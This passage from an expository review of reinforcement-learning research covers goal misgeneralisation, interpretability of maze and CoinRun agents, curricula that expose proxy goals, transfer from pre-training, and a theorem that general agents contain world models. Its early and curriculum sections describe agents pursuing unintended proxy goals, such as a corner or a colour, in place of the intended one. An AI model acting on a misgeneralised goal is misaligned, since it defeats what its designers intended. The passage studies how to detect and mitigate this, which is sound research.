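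A little variety in training helped less in mazes than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent controlling a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was. Training must therefore vary enough that the simpler habit earns poor rewards, and the amount of variation needed differs between environments.

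Agents can also learn to pursue features other than position in place of the intended goal. In another maze, the goal in training was always a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training gave it no reason to prefer shape to colour, since the goal had always had both. In a third environment, agents earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen, evidently because it had not learned to distinguish them from keys in the maze.

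### The diversity hypothesis

Before these experiments, Hilton and colleagues had proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. In a CoinRun agent trained for about two billion steps, they found that one middle layer responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour patterns, and later layers contained mixtures that were hard to decipher. This fits the hypothesis, because the level generator rearranges the objects, but the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules.

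To test it, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent, judging whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows the ratings averaged over the two agents and the two raters.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range across agents and raters |
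|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its own training levels, so the agents differed in what they had learned rather than in how well they did in training. When an agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

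The upward trend is large, but the ratings are unreliable. The two raters gave the same agent, trained on 100 levels, scores of 52.5 and 8.75 per cent. They did not know the number of levels, but could partly guess it from how smooth the value estimates looked. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

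The experiment is also limited because it changed only the number of levels. It supports the claim that varied layouts lead to interpretable object features, but it does not test the more interesting claim that variety must come at the same level of abstraction as the features. The researchers did try varying the game's graphics, hoping that a method for generating images that activate a given unit would then produce something recognisable, but it still produced clouds of colour. They suspect that the variety has to be relevant to the task, since an agent can solve CoinRun by picking out small configurations of pixels.

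Hilton and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses such a feature by editing the network's weights to remove the one for buzzsaws. Fatal collisions with buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other causes of failure hardly changed. With the original network and invisible buzzsaws, the figure was 32.20 per cent. The agent therefore uses the feature, but the network also has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

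This network had a feature that responded strongly to coins, although coins had only appeared at the end of a level. At one point, a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the value estimate from 95 to 98 per cent, apparently because the network misclassified it as a coin. A network can thus encode an object whose position never varies and use it in estimating value. But its policy might not turn back for a coin the agent had passed. The agent is always in the centre of the screen and the coin was always ahead, so no coin appeared in the left half of the image during training.

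### A maze network with a movable target

The mouse that headed for the corner ignored the cheese, but the activity inside its network may still have represented the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

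Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the distance from the split to the cheese along the maze's paths. The straight-line distance from the split still mattered after the researchers controlled for the path distance. Cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the agent even though the path to it may be long, which suggests that the agent's choice of target depends on both kinds of distance.

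Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of values that roughly corresponds to the maze. By eye, they picked out 11 that became active wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in other mazes. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The same-place replacement is a good control because it also disturbs the network but doesn't carry a false location. The channels must also carry some information besides the cheese's location, or the second figure would be close to zero.

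A simpler intervention set a single value in one channel to a high number, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, which is the kind of predicted mistake needed in the key-finding example.

To measure reliability, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the agent at each square in turn, and computed how likely it was to walk there directly. If the direct path has $n$ steps and the agent takes the right one at step $i$ with probability $p_i$, the score is

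$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

so that long and short paths are comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound higher than they are. For a square ten steps away with exactly the average score, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3 per cent, and with all 11 channels it is about 2.6 per cent. The agent may still arrive after a detour, and some squares are much easier targets than others. The edits worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

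The network therefore encodes a location and uses it to choose a route, even in mazes it has never seen. It can also use an edited location, though unreliably, which suggests that part of the route-finding is separate from what the agent is looking for. As in Sokoban, however, the agent sees everything from above, and the network's design supplies the spatial layout.

### Which feature an agent goes for

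The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was a single case. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for general patterns in how agents choose between such objects. They trained 12 agents in random 8 by 8 mazes, each to find one kind of object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. They then retrained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object, which made 108 agents in all. Each stage of training lasted three million steps.

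For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a training goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $V$, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

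$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

An agent should choose an object over one that scores 100 points lower 64 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' choices therefore largely follow a ranking, though nothing in training required one. The figure doesn't measure how well an agent's training predicts its choices, because the scores come from those choices.

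Shape outweighed colour on average. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds went for red things much more than for diamonds. The earlier preference for the yellow gem therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the average, since the result seems to depend on which shape competes with which colour. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the type of network, which other researchers have found to favour shape when classifying images.

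Agents also kept pursuing early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training could interfere with learning the second goal. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses far less than one trained on red crosses from the start. Red already identified the goal, so the agent gained little by learning the shape, much as the end of the level had made the coin redundant in CoinRun.

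Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It assigns a value to every colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of two of these. The model then simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features until the imaginary agent pursues the goal reliably enough. A matrix fitted to all the agents sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of the gain spills over to other features. If all values start at zero and the simulated training runs to completion, the value of object $o$ after training on goal $g$ is

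$$v(o) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

where $K$ adds up the fitted similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of the other, and $\tau$ is a constant fitted at 0.698. For a red cross, $K(g,g)$ is $4.516 + 8.882 - 2 \times 0.414 = 12.57$. The similarity of a blue cross to it is 7.87, which gives the blue cross a value of 0.90. The table compares objects that share only the goal's shape with objects that share only its colour, using the published similarities.

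| Goal in training | Same shape, other colour | Same colour, other shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.90 | Red ring: 0.35 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.60 | Red ring: 0.68 |

The model turns values into choices by weighting each object by $e^{v}$ and the outcome of reaching neither by 1. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent trained on red crosses should reach the cross first in about 50 per cent of episodes, the ring in 29 per cent, and neither in 21 per cent. The second row reproduces the preference for red over diamonds. These figures are rough because the full model starts from slightly negative values and runs for a limited number of steps.

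The full model used 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and predicted choices almost as well for training histories left out of the fitting as for those included. The average divergence between its predictions and the observed choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. The divergence was 0.207 for a version that considered only the last stage of training and 0.155 for a version that ignored the order of the stages, so an agent's earlier goals matter but their order usually makes little difference.

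The values in this model describe behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them in the networks' activity. The persistence of early goals therefore shows that something specific carries over between stages of training, but not how the network represents it. The training curves give a further hint, in that performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but did not drop for some pairs of goals because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. The study used one type of network and one training run for each history, all in small mazes visible from above.

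### Training on the levels that expose the habit

Moving the coin in two per cent of training levels helped considerably in CoinRun, but a designer who doesn't suspect the problem may not include any such levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether an automatic curriculum can find these levels when they are rare and train the agent on them more often. Their curricula choose levels by regret, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable return. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the unintended goal there can lose the agent reward.

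Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best possible, or at most 0.01 below it if 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can end with an agent that never learned to look for cheese.

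Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary choose the mix of levels that maximises the agent's regret, and trains the agent to minimise its regret on that mix. Against a corner-seeking agent, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the loss can be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes a perfect adversary and an agent that can see the whole level.

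Real curricula only approximate this. The researchers compared them with random sampling in three small grid environments, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In a maze with cheese usually in one corner, and in a version of the game with keys and chests, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the intended goal only when the share was around 10 per cent. In the third environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

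In the corner maze, every regret-based curriculum succeeded with a share of 1 per cent, and some succeeded with less. The best combination succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero. It paired ACCEL, which makes altered copies of useful levels, with an exact calculation of the best achievable return. That calculation is feasible only in environments this simple.

Without that exact calculation, the curriculum has to estimate regret from the agent's best return so far on a level. This estimate was misleading in the keys and chests environment because chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

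When the training set included no distinguishing levels, curricula that could only replay levels, or edit them without moving the cheese away from the corner, could not prevent the failure. ACCEL still could if its random edits could create distinguishing levels. The designers did not need to know about the habit in advance, but the editor had to be able to vary the right feature, and the reward had to be correct in the resulting unusual levels.

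## When pre-trained weights help without a shared concept

Brown and Young traced which features of an old goal an agent kept pursuing, but most researchers who study transfer measure only how fast or how well a trained network learns the next task, as in the fine-tuning results from XLand and Kinetix. Pre-training can improve that learning for several reasons, and one way to separate them is to vary what the network trained on first.

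### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if the seekers can see none of them and lose 1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite reward. Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and the hiders get some time to prepare before the seekers can move. Agents get no reward for touching objects, but as each side adapted to the other, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes.

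The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on five new tasks and compared them with a fresh network and with one already trained in the same kind of world by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear to the left or right and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agent |
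| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Better than both baselines |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the exploration agent, reached slightly more slowly |

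The advantages were small. OpenAI's summary of the work concedes that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve either performance or learning speed.

This comparison is more informative than the one in XLand, which used only a fresh network as a baseline, because the exploration agent also has trained weights and has learned to move around and push boxes. Any advantage the hide-and-seek agent has over the exploration agent must come from something more specific to hide-and-seek, though that could still be a habit of movement.

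Shelter construction is the most surprising result. The hiders had built shelters throughout the later part of their training, yet they learned to enclose a cylinder no better than an agent that had only explored. Baker and colleagues attribute this to "entangled" representations, from which fine-tuning cannot easily extract a single skill. They conjecture that the three better results came from reusing features, and that the other two tests would require reusing whole skills, which is harder. This is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the network's internals. The building skill may, for instance, have depended on the presence of seekers, which the test lacked.

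Lock and return closely resembles the task of going home in the key-finding example, so it is the best evidence here for anything like spatial awareness, though still modest. The agents receive the properties of objects as numbers rather than through a camera, and remembering a starting point may only require storing its coordinates. The agent may also have learned to do this only during fine-tuning.

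### Wikipedia and robot control

Hide-and-seek at least has boxes and walls in common with the tests. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, started from networks whose earlier training had nothing to do with the new task. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything out for itself. An algorithm called the Decision Transformer treats each recording as a sequence:

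$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} r_k$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the reward still to come in an episode of $N$ steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To use the trained network as an agent, one sets the first $\hat R$ to a high value, and the network produces actions like those that led to high rewards in the recordings.

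Since the network predicts the next item in a sequence, it can also train on text. Reid and colleagues trained a small transformer on over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it to control simulated robots that run, hop or walk. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an existing language model 144 times larger, on the same tasks. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert policy.

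The ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets, the Wikipedia network 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1. A network pre-trained to predict image pixels scored 3.7. On the recordings that included expert play, the Wikipedia network took 36 to 48 minutes to train, while the Decision Transformer took about three hours. The two used different implementations, which may explain some of the gap.

Reid and colleagues inferred that text and other sequences may share some universal structure, and foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL". Pre-training on Wikipedia could teach a model something abstract that helps with hopping, such as attending to the right earlier parts of a sequence, though it is hard to imagine a concept from Wikipedia that would help.

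They also ran a version of the frozen-network test, in which they fixed the transformer's main layers and trained only the layers that translate states, actions and rewards into and out of it. Scores fell from 43.3 to 26.4 for the running robot, from 77.8 to 63.3 for the walker and from 82.1 to 57.7 for the hopper, so the features learned from text were not enough by themselves. The published comparison doesn't show whether those features contributed anything, because it includes only the frozen and fine-tuned versions and not a frozen network with random weights.

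### Random symbols do as well

A year later, *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provided a version of the missing comparison by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless data. A program created 100 states, assigned random probabilities for moving from each state to the others, and used them to generate a Markov chain, a long sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. The transformer learned to predict the next state before the usual fine-tuning on robot recordings. The study covered 12 datasets, with 20 runs on each.

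| Data used before fine-tuning | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |

These scores are lower than those of Reid and colleagues partly because they were measured at the end of training, while the earlier study used the best result during training. Pre-training on Markov chain data worked better than pre-training on Wikipedia with a quarter as many updates, and with only 1,000 updates it scored 70.5, about the same as Wikipedia. Making each state depend on two or five earlier states, which would make the data slightly more like language, didn't help.

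The row for independent symbols is the most telling. Every symbol was equally likely at each step, whatever came before, so there was nothing to learn about sequences. The best a network can do is give each of the 100 symbols a probability of 0.01, for an average loss of

$$-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$$

A network that has learned this perfectly has learned to ignore its input. It still went on to outperform the network trained on Wikipedia.

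The study repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and uses plain layered networks with no attention to earlier steps. Here the invented data consisted of random states, actions and next states, and the network learned to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state and action. If $\Delta(s,a)$ is the list of states that followed $s$ and $a$ in the data, the best prediction is the point $x$ that minimises

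$$\sum_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \lVert x - s' \rVert^2$$

This point is the average of the listed states. When each next state is drawn independently, the averages for different inputs converge as the data grow, so the ideal network gives the same output for every input. Training on such data raised the average score from 78.0 to 83.7, compared with 84.9 for data in which the next state depended on the current one. More than four fifths of the gain was therefore possible without any such dependence in the data.

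It is fair to conclude that pre-training can help an agent without giving it any concept that the new task uses. The study goes further, concluding that the gains from Wikipedia are not due to special properties of language. This is likely but does not strictly follow, because two kinds of training can produce similar gains for different reasons. A stronger test would compare them on a task where they should differ, such as one that depends on events many steps earlier. The gains were also uneven. Based on the published averages, two of the 12 datasets, both for the hopping robot, accounted for almost half of the Markov chain's total improvement, and scores on the four datasets labelled "medium" rose by only half a point on average.

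### What else the weights could contribute

The study's tentative explanation for the gains is that pre-training may have made optimisation smoother. An earlier analysis of the Wikipedia effect, Takagi's *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022), partly supports this. Takagi found that the weights of the pre-trained transformers changed little during fine-tuning. He attributed part of the image network's failure to very large gradients, which determine each weight update, and to gradient clipping, which caps their size. If so, that network may have failed because it was hard to train further, regardless of what it had learned about images.

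For text, Takagi proposed an explanation closer to reuse. A text-trained network learned efficiently even when it saw no earlier steps of the episode, and he suggested that pre-training had given it context-like information. But pre-training on independent random symbols can't provide such information, so the information can't be necessary for a gain of that size.

The most detailed experiments on this question used image classifiers rather than agents. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned them on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They then cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks preserve parts of objects, but single-pixel blocks preserve only the pixel values, which makes learned detectors for edges or wheels useless.

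On the photographs and clip art, the pre-trained network's advantage in accuracy over a fresh one shrank as the blocks got smaller, which is what one would expect if it had been reusing its visual features. On the sketches, which look least like photographs, the advantage did not shrink in this way, so something else must have been helping. Fresh networks also learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, while pre-trained ones kept roughly the same pace. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the benefit to speed does not depend on reusing features.

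That conclusion matters for agents because so much of the evidence for transfer in reinforcement learning is faster learning. One could adapt the experiment to the key-finding agent by fine-tuning it in rooms with scrambled camera images. If its head start over a fresh network stayed the same, recognising walls and doors could not be the cause.

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked where in the space of possible weights the networks ended up. They took two trained networks with weights $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$ and tested the mixtures between them:

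$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Mixing the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad network, because the two sets of weights solve the problem in incompatible ways. This happened with networks trained from scratch, even when they started from the same random weights. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights could be mixed in any proportion with no sudden loss of performance, which indicates that they lay in one broad region of good solutions, called a basin. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. Their features in an early layer had a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch on the same X-rays.

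Pre-training can therefore provide useful features, weights that are easy to train, a starting point inside a good basin, or some combination of these. Random symbols could have supplied trainable weights or a good starting point, but they can hardly have supplied features of a hopping robot. A good starting point can have lasting effects. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* found that image networks initialised with transferred layers still generalised better after extensive fine-tuning, so an advantage that persists to the end of training does not prove a shared concept either.

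### The same structure in different weights

Conversely, two networks can represent the same thing with quite different weights. Suppose one driving agent records the car's distance from the middle of the road in unit 1 and its speed in unit 2, while another does the reverse. Compared unit by unit, they would seem to have nothing in common, but swapping the two units in one of them would make them identical.

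Joining networks tests for this kind of hidden agreement. A researcher takes the encoder of one agent, the part that turns an image into internal activity, and connects it to the controller of another, which turns activity into actions. In between goes a simple mapping $T$, fitted to pairs of matching observations $o_i$ and $o'_i$:

$$\min_T \sum_i \left\lVert T\,e_A(o_i) - e_B(o'_i) \right\rVert^2$$

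where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two encoders. If $T$ can only rotate and reflect the activity, it cannot do much of the work itself, so good driving by the joined agent would suggest that both encoders had arranged the information in similar ways. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They joined agents that had trained separately on visual and task variations of a car-racing game, and reported high performance without further training.

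This is better evidence of shared structure than a head start in fine-tuning, because the weights of both parts stay fixed. But the method needs matching observations, so someone must already know which scenes in the two versions of the game correspond. The agents also learned closely related driving tasks. Any agent that drives well from images needs to pick out the road, so agreement on this doesn't show that either encoder would be useful for a task other than racing.

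### Comparing navigation agents with different targets

In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) trained agents on different tasks in the same place and compared the visual parts of their networks. Each agent used a camera to search a detailed reconstruction of a real building for an object such as a fridge. The researchers divided the possible targets at random into two sets and trained several agents on each set.

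They used a variant of canonical correlation analysis, the method that Jin and Jia applied to mazes, which finds matching patterns even if two networks spread them over their units differently. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the $k$th pair of matched patterns and $\alpha_k$ measures how much that pattern contributes to the network's activity, the distance between two networks is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \rho_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

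A distance of, say, 0.3 means little by itself, because two networks trained on the same task from different random weights also differ. The 2020 study therefore used that difference as a baseline. Agents trained on different targets were no further apart than agents trained on the same ones. The result held in four other environments and with a second type of vision network.

The researchers then froze the visual part of an agent trained on one set of targets and trained a new policy on the other set. This took fewer episodes than training everything from scratch. Fine-tuning the old policy with the visual part still frozen was even faster, and Wijmans and colleagues attribute this further speedup to general navigation skills. In another experiment, agents navigated to given coordinates in six different layouts of an apartment. The visual part learned in three of them again worked well in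 the other three.

Since the visual part cannot change, this is stronger evidence of reuse than the hide-and-seek results. But the agent may learn faster partly because freezing the visual part, which holds about 80 per cent of its weights, leaves far fewer to learn. The researchers chose this large share because with a smaller one the agent could perform the task even when the frozen visual part had random weights. Good performance with a frozen component can therefore reflect how well the rest of the network adapts more than what the component contributes.

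The comparison also does not show that spatial awareness carries over, because it leaves out the recurrent memory, which a camera agent needs to keep track of its position. The researchers point out that the tasks are also similar. Finding a fridge and finding a sofa in the same flat require recognising the same walls and doorways, so networks trained on the two tasks would probably represent the flat in similar ways. The distance measure does not show whether the matched patterns are useful for either task.

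### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned networks, but looked at how they extrapolate from a little new data rather than how fast they learn. If a network organises its inputs around some underlying state, it should give similar answers for two inputs with the same state whenever it learns a new quantity that depends on that state. The researchers chose a state or law they suspected the network had learned, fine-tuned the network on a small dataset generated from it, and checked whether the network's answers for other inputs were consistent with that state or law.

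Their best-known example used a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits, which became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. In Newton's mechanics, each orbit follows from a force

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant, so halving the distance quadruples the force. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, it extrapolated poorly. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formulas did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

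The network had evidently not organised what it had learned around Newtonian forces, but it could still have learned some other regularity that worked well for its original task. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately without a law of force, and a network trained only to continue orbits may never need one. The test therefore rules out only one proposed concept at a time. The same study found that networks trained on the board game Othello tended to extrapolate more from which moves were legal next than from the full position of the pieces.

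These experiments used sequence models, which predict what comes next but do not act to earn a reward. To run a similar test on a reinforcement-learning agent, a researcher could fine-tune the key-finding network to report the agent's distance from its starting point, using examples from only half of each room. An agent that encoded position should extend its answers smoothly to the other half, while one that recognised particular views might not.

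### Agents that succeed with inaccurate predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ran a related test on agents but did not fine-tune them on a new quantity. Some agents have a separate part that predicts how their internal representation will change after an action. Two of the three systems studied, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, use reward to learn this part along with a policy. The third, LeWM, learns to predict without reward, and a planning procedure then uses its predictions. The three simple tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

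Let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state, $r(s)$ the network's representation of state $s$, and $\hat f$ its learned prediction. The study calls the model faithful if different states always have different representations and

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a))$$

Predicting from the representation must give the same result as letting the environment move on and then representing the new state. To test this, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions. They gave each system the start of an episode and the list of actions, and it predicted the rest without access to later observations. They scored the predictions by $R^2$ against the representations that the network produced when given the actual observations.

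DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards while scoring very low on this test. In the cart-and-pole task, predictions by systems trained on images became inaccurate within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes could still read positions from the networks well, with errors mostly below 7 per cent of those from a control with shuffled answers. Velocity errors were larger, at 3 to 22 per cent of the control's. A successful agent can therefore encode where things are but predict their movement badly.

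Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed why probes miss this. They gave a planner the real cart-and-pole simulator and then added noise to the simulator's transitions. The reward fell, but the probes still recovered the current state perfectly, because the noise affected the predictions and not the representation.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may have the relevant knowledge despite their low scores. The researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may contain their own predictive information, which compensates for errors in the explicit model. Random actions may also take the system into situations that a competent agent rarely meets. Each system faced only one task per environment, so the study doesn't show how the errors would affect an agent with a new goal. For example, an agent that has to bring the cart to a mark while keeping the pole upright might depend on the very velocities that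 its model predicts incorrectly.

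## The theorem that general agents contain a world model

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards while predicting the results of their actions badly, but each faced a single task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, anyone who studies its choices can work out how its environment responds to its actions. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, even if its designers gave it no separate part for prediction.

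Researchers have long disagreed about whether agents need a world model. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting. But the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a controller that takes the same action in every state.

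The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an estimate, with bounded error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A network that only records where things are does not have a world model in this sense.

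### Goals, depth and failure

The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, always observes its current state, and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and the same history always lead to the same action.

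A basic goal specifies target states, or states paired with actions, and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of basic goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of basic goals in it. A composite goal consists of several alternative sequential goals, and its depth is that of the deepest one. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This composite goal has two alternatives, each of depth 3.

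The theorem requires the agent to be competent but not perfect. For every composite goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi')$$

The maximum is the best chance any policy $\pi'$ has of achieving the goal, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's failure rate relative to that maximum. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

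For any such agent with $n$ greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The limit gets tighter as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals. When a transition always or never happens, the right-hand side is zero. In a maze where moves never fail, an agent that meets the condition for goals of depth 3 therefore reveals the whole layout exactly.

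### Recovering one probability

Suppose a house has a door that sticks. This example and its figures are invented. The state $s$ is standing at the door, the action $a$ is pushing, and $s'$ is being in the next room. A push works with probability $p = 0.35$, and the agent can always walk round and try again. A researcher who doesn't know $p$ can give the agent goals and see what it does first. The agent starts somewhere else in the house, so an opening push touches nothing and only signals a choice. The procedure is as follows:

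1. Fix a number of attempts at the door, $m = 20$. Each attempt adds two basic goals, one for pushing at the door and one for the result. With one more for the opening action, the depth is $2m+1 = 41$.
2. Pick a threshold $k$ and offer a composite goal. The agent can push first and then get through the door at most $k$ times in 20 attempts, or wait first and then get through more than $k$ times.
3. Record the first action, which commits the agent to one side of the offer.
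4. Raise $k$ from 0 until the agent first pushes instead of waiting. Call this value $k^*$ and estimate $p$ as $k^*/m$.

Every push at the door counts as an attempt, so the agent can't improve its chances by retrying. Since it can always get back to the door, its best chance depends only on the number of successful pushes, $X$, which follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{m}{r} p^r (1-p)^{m-r}$$

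| Threshold $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | First action of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
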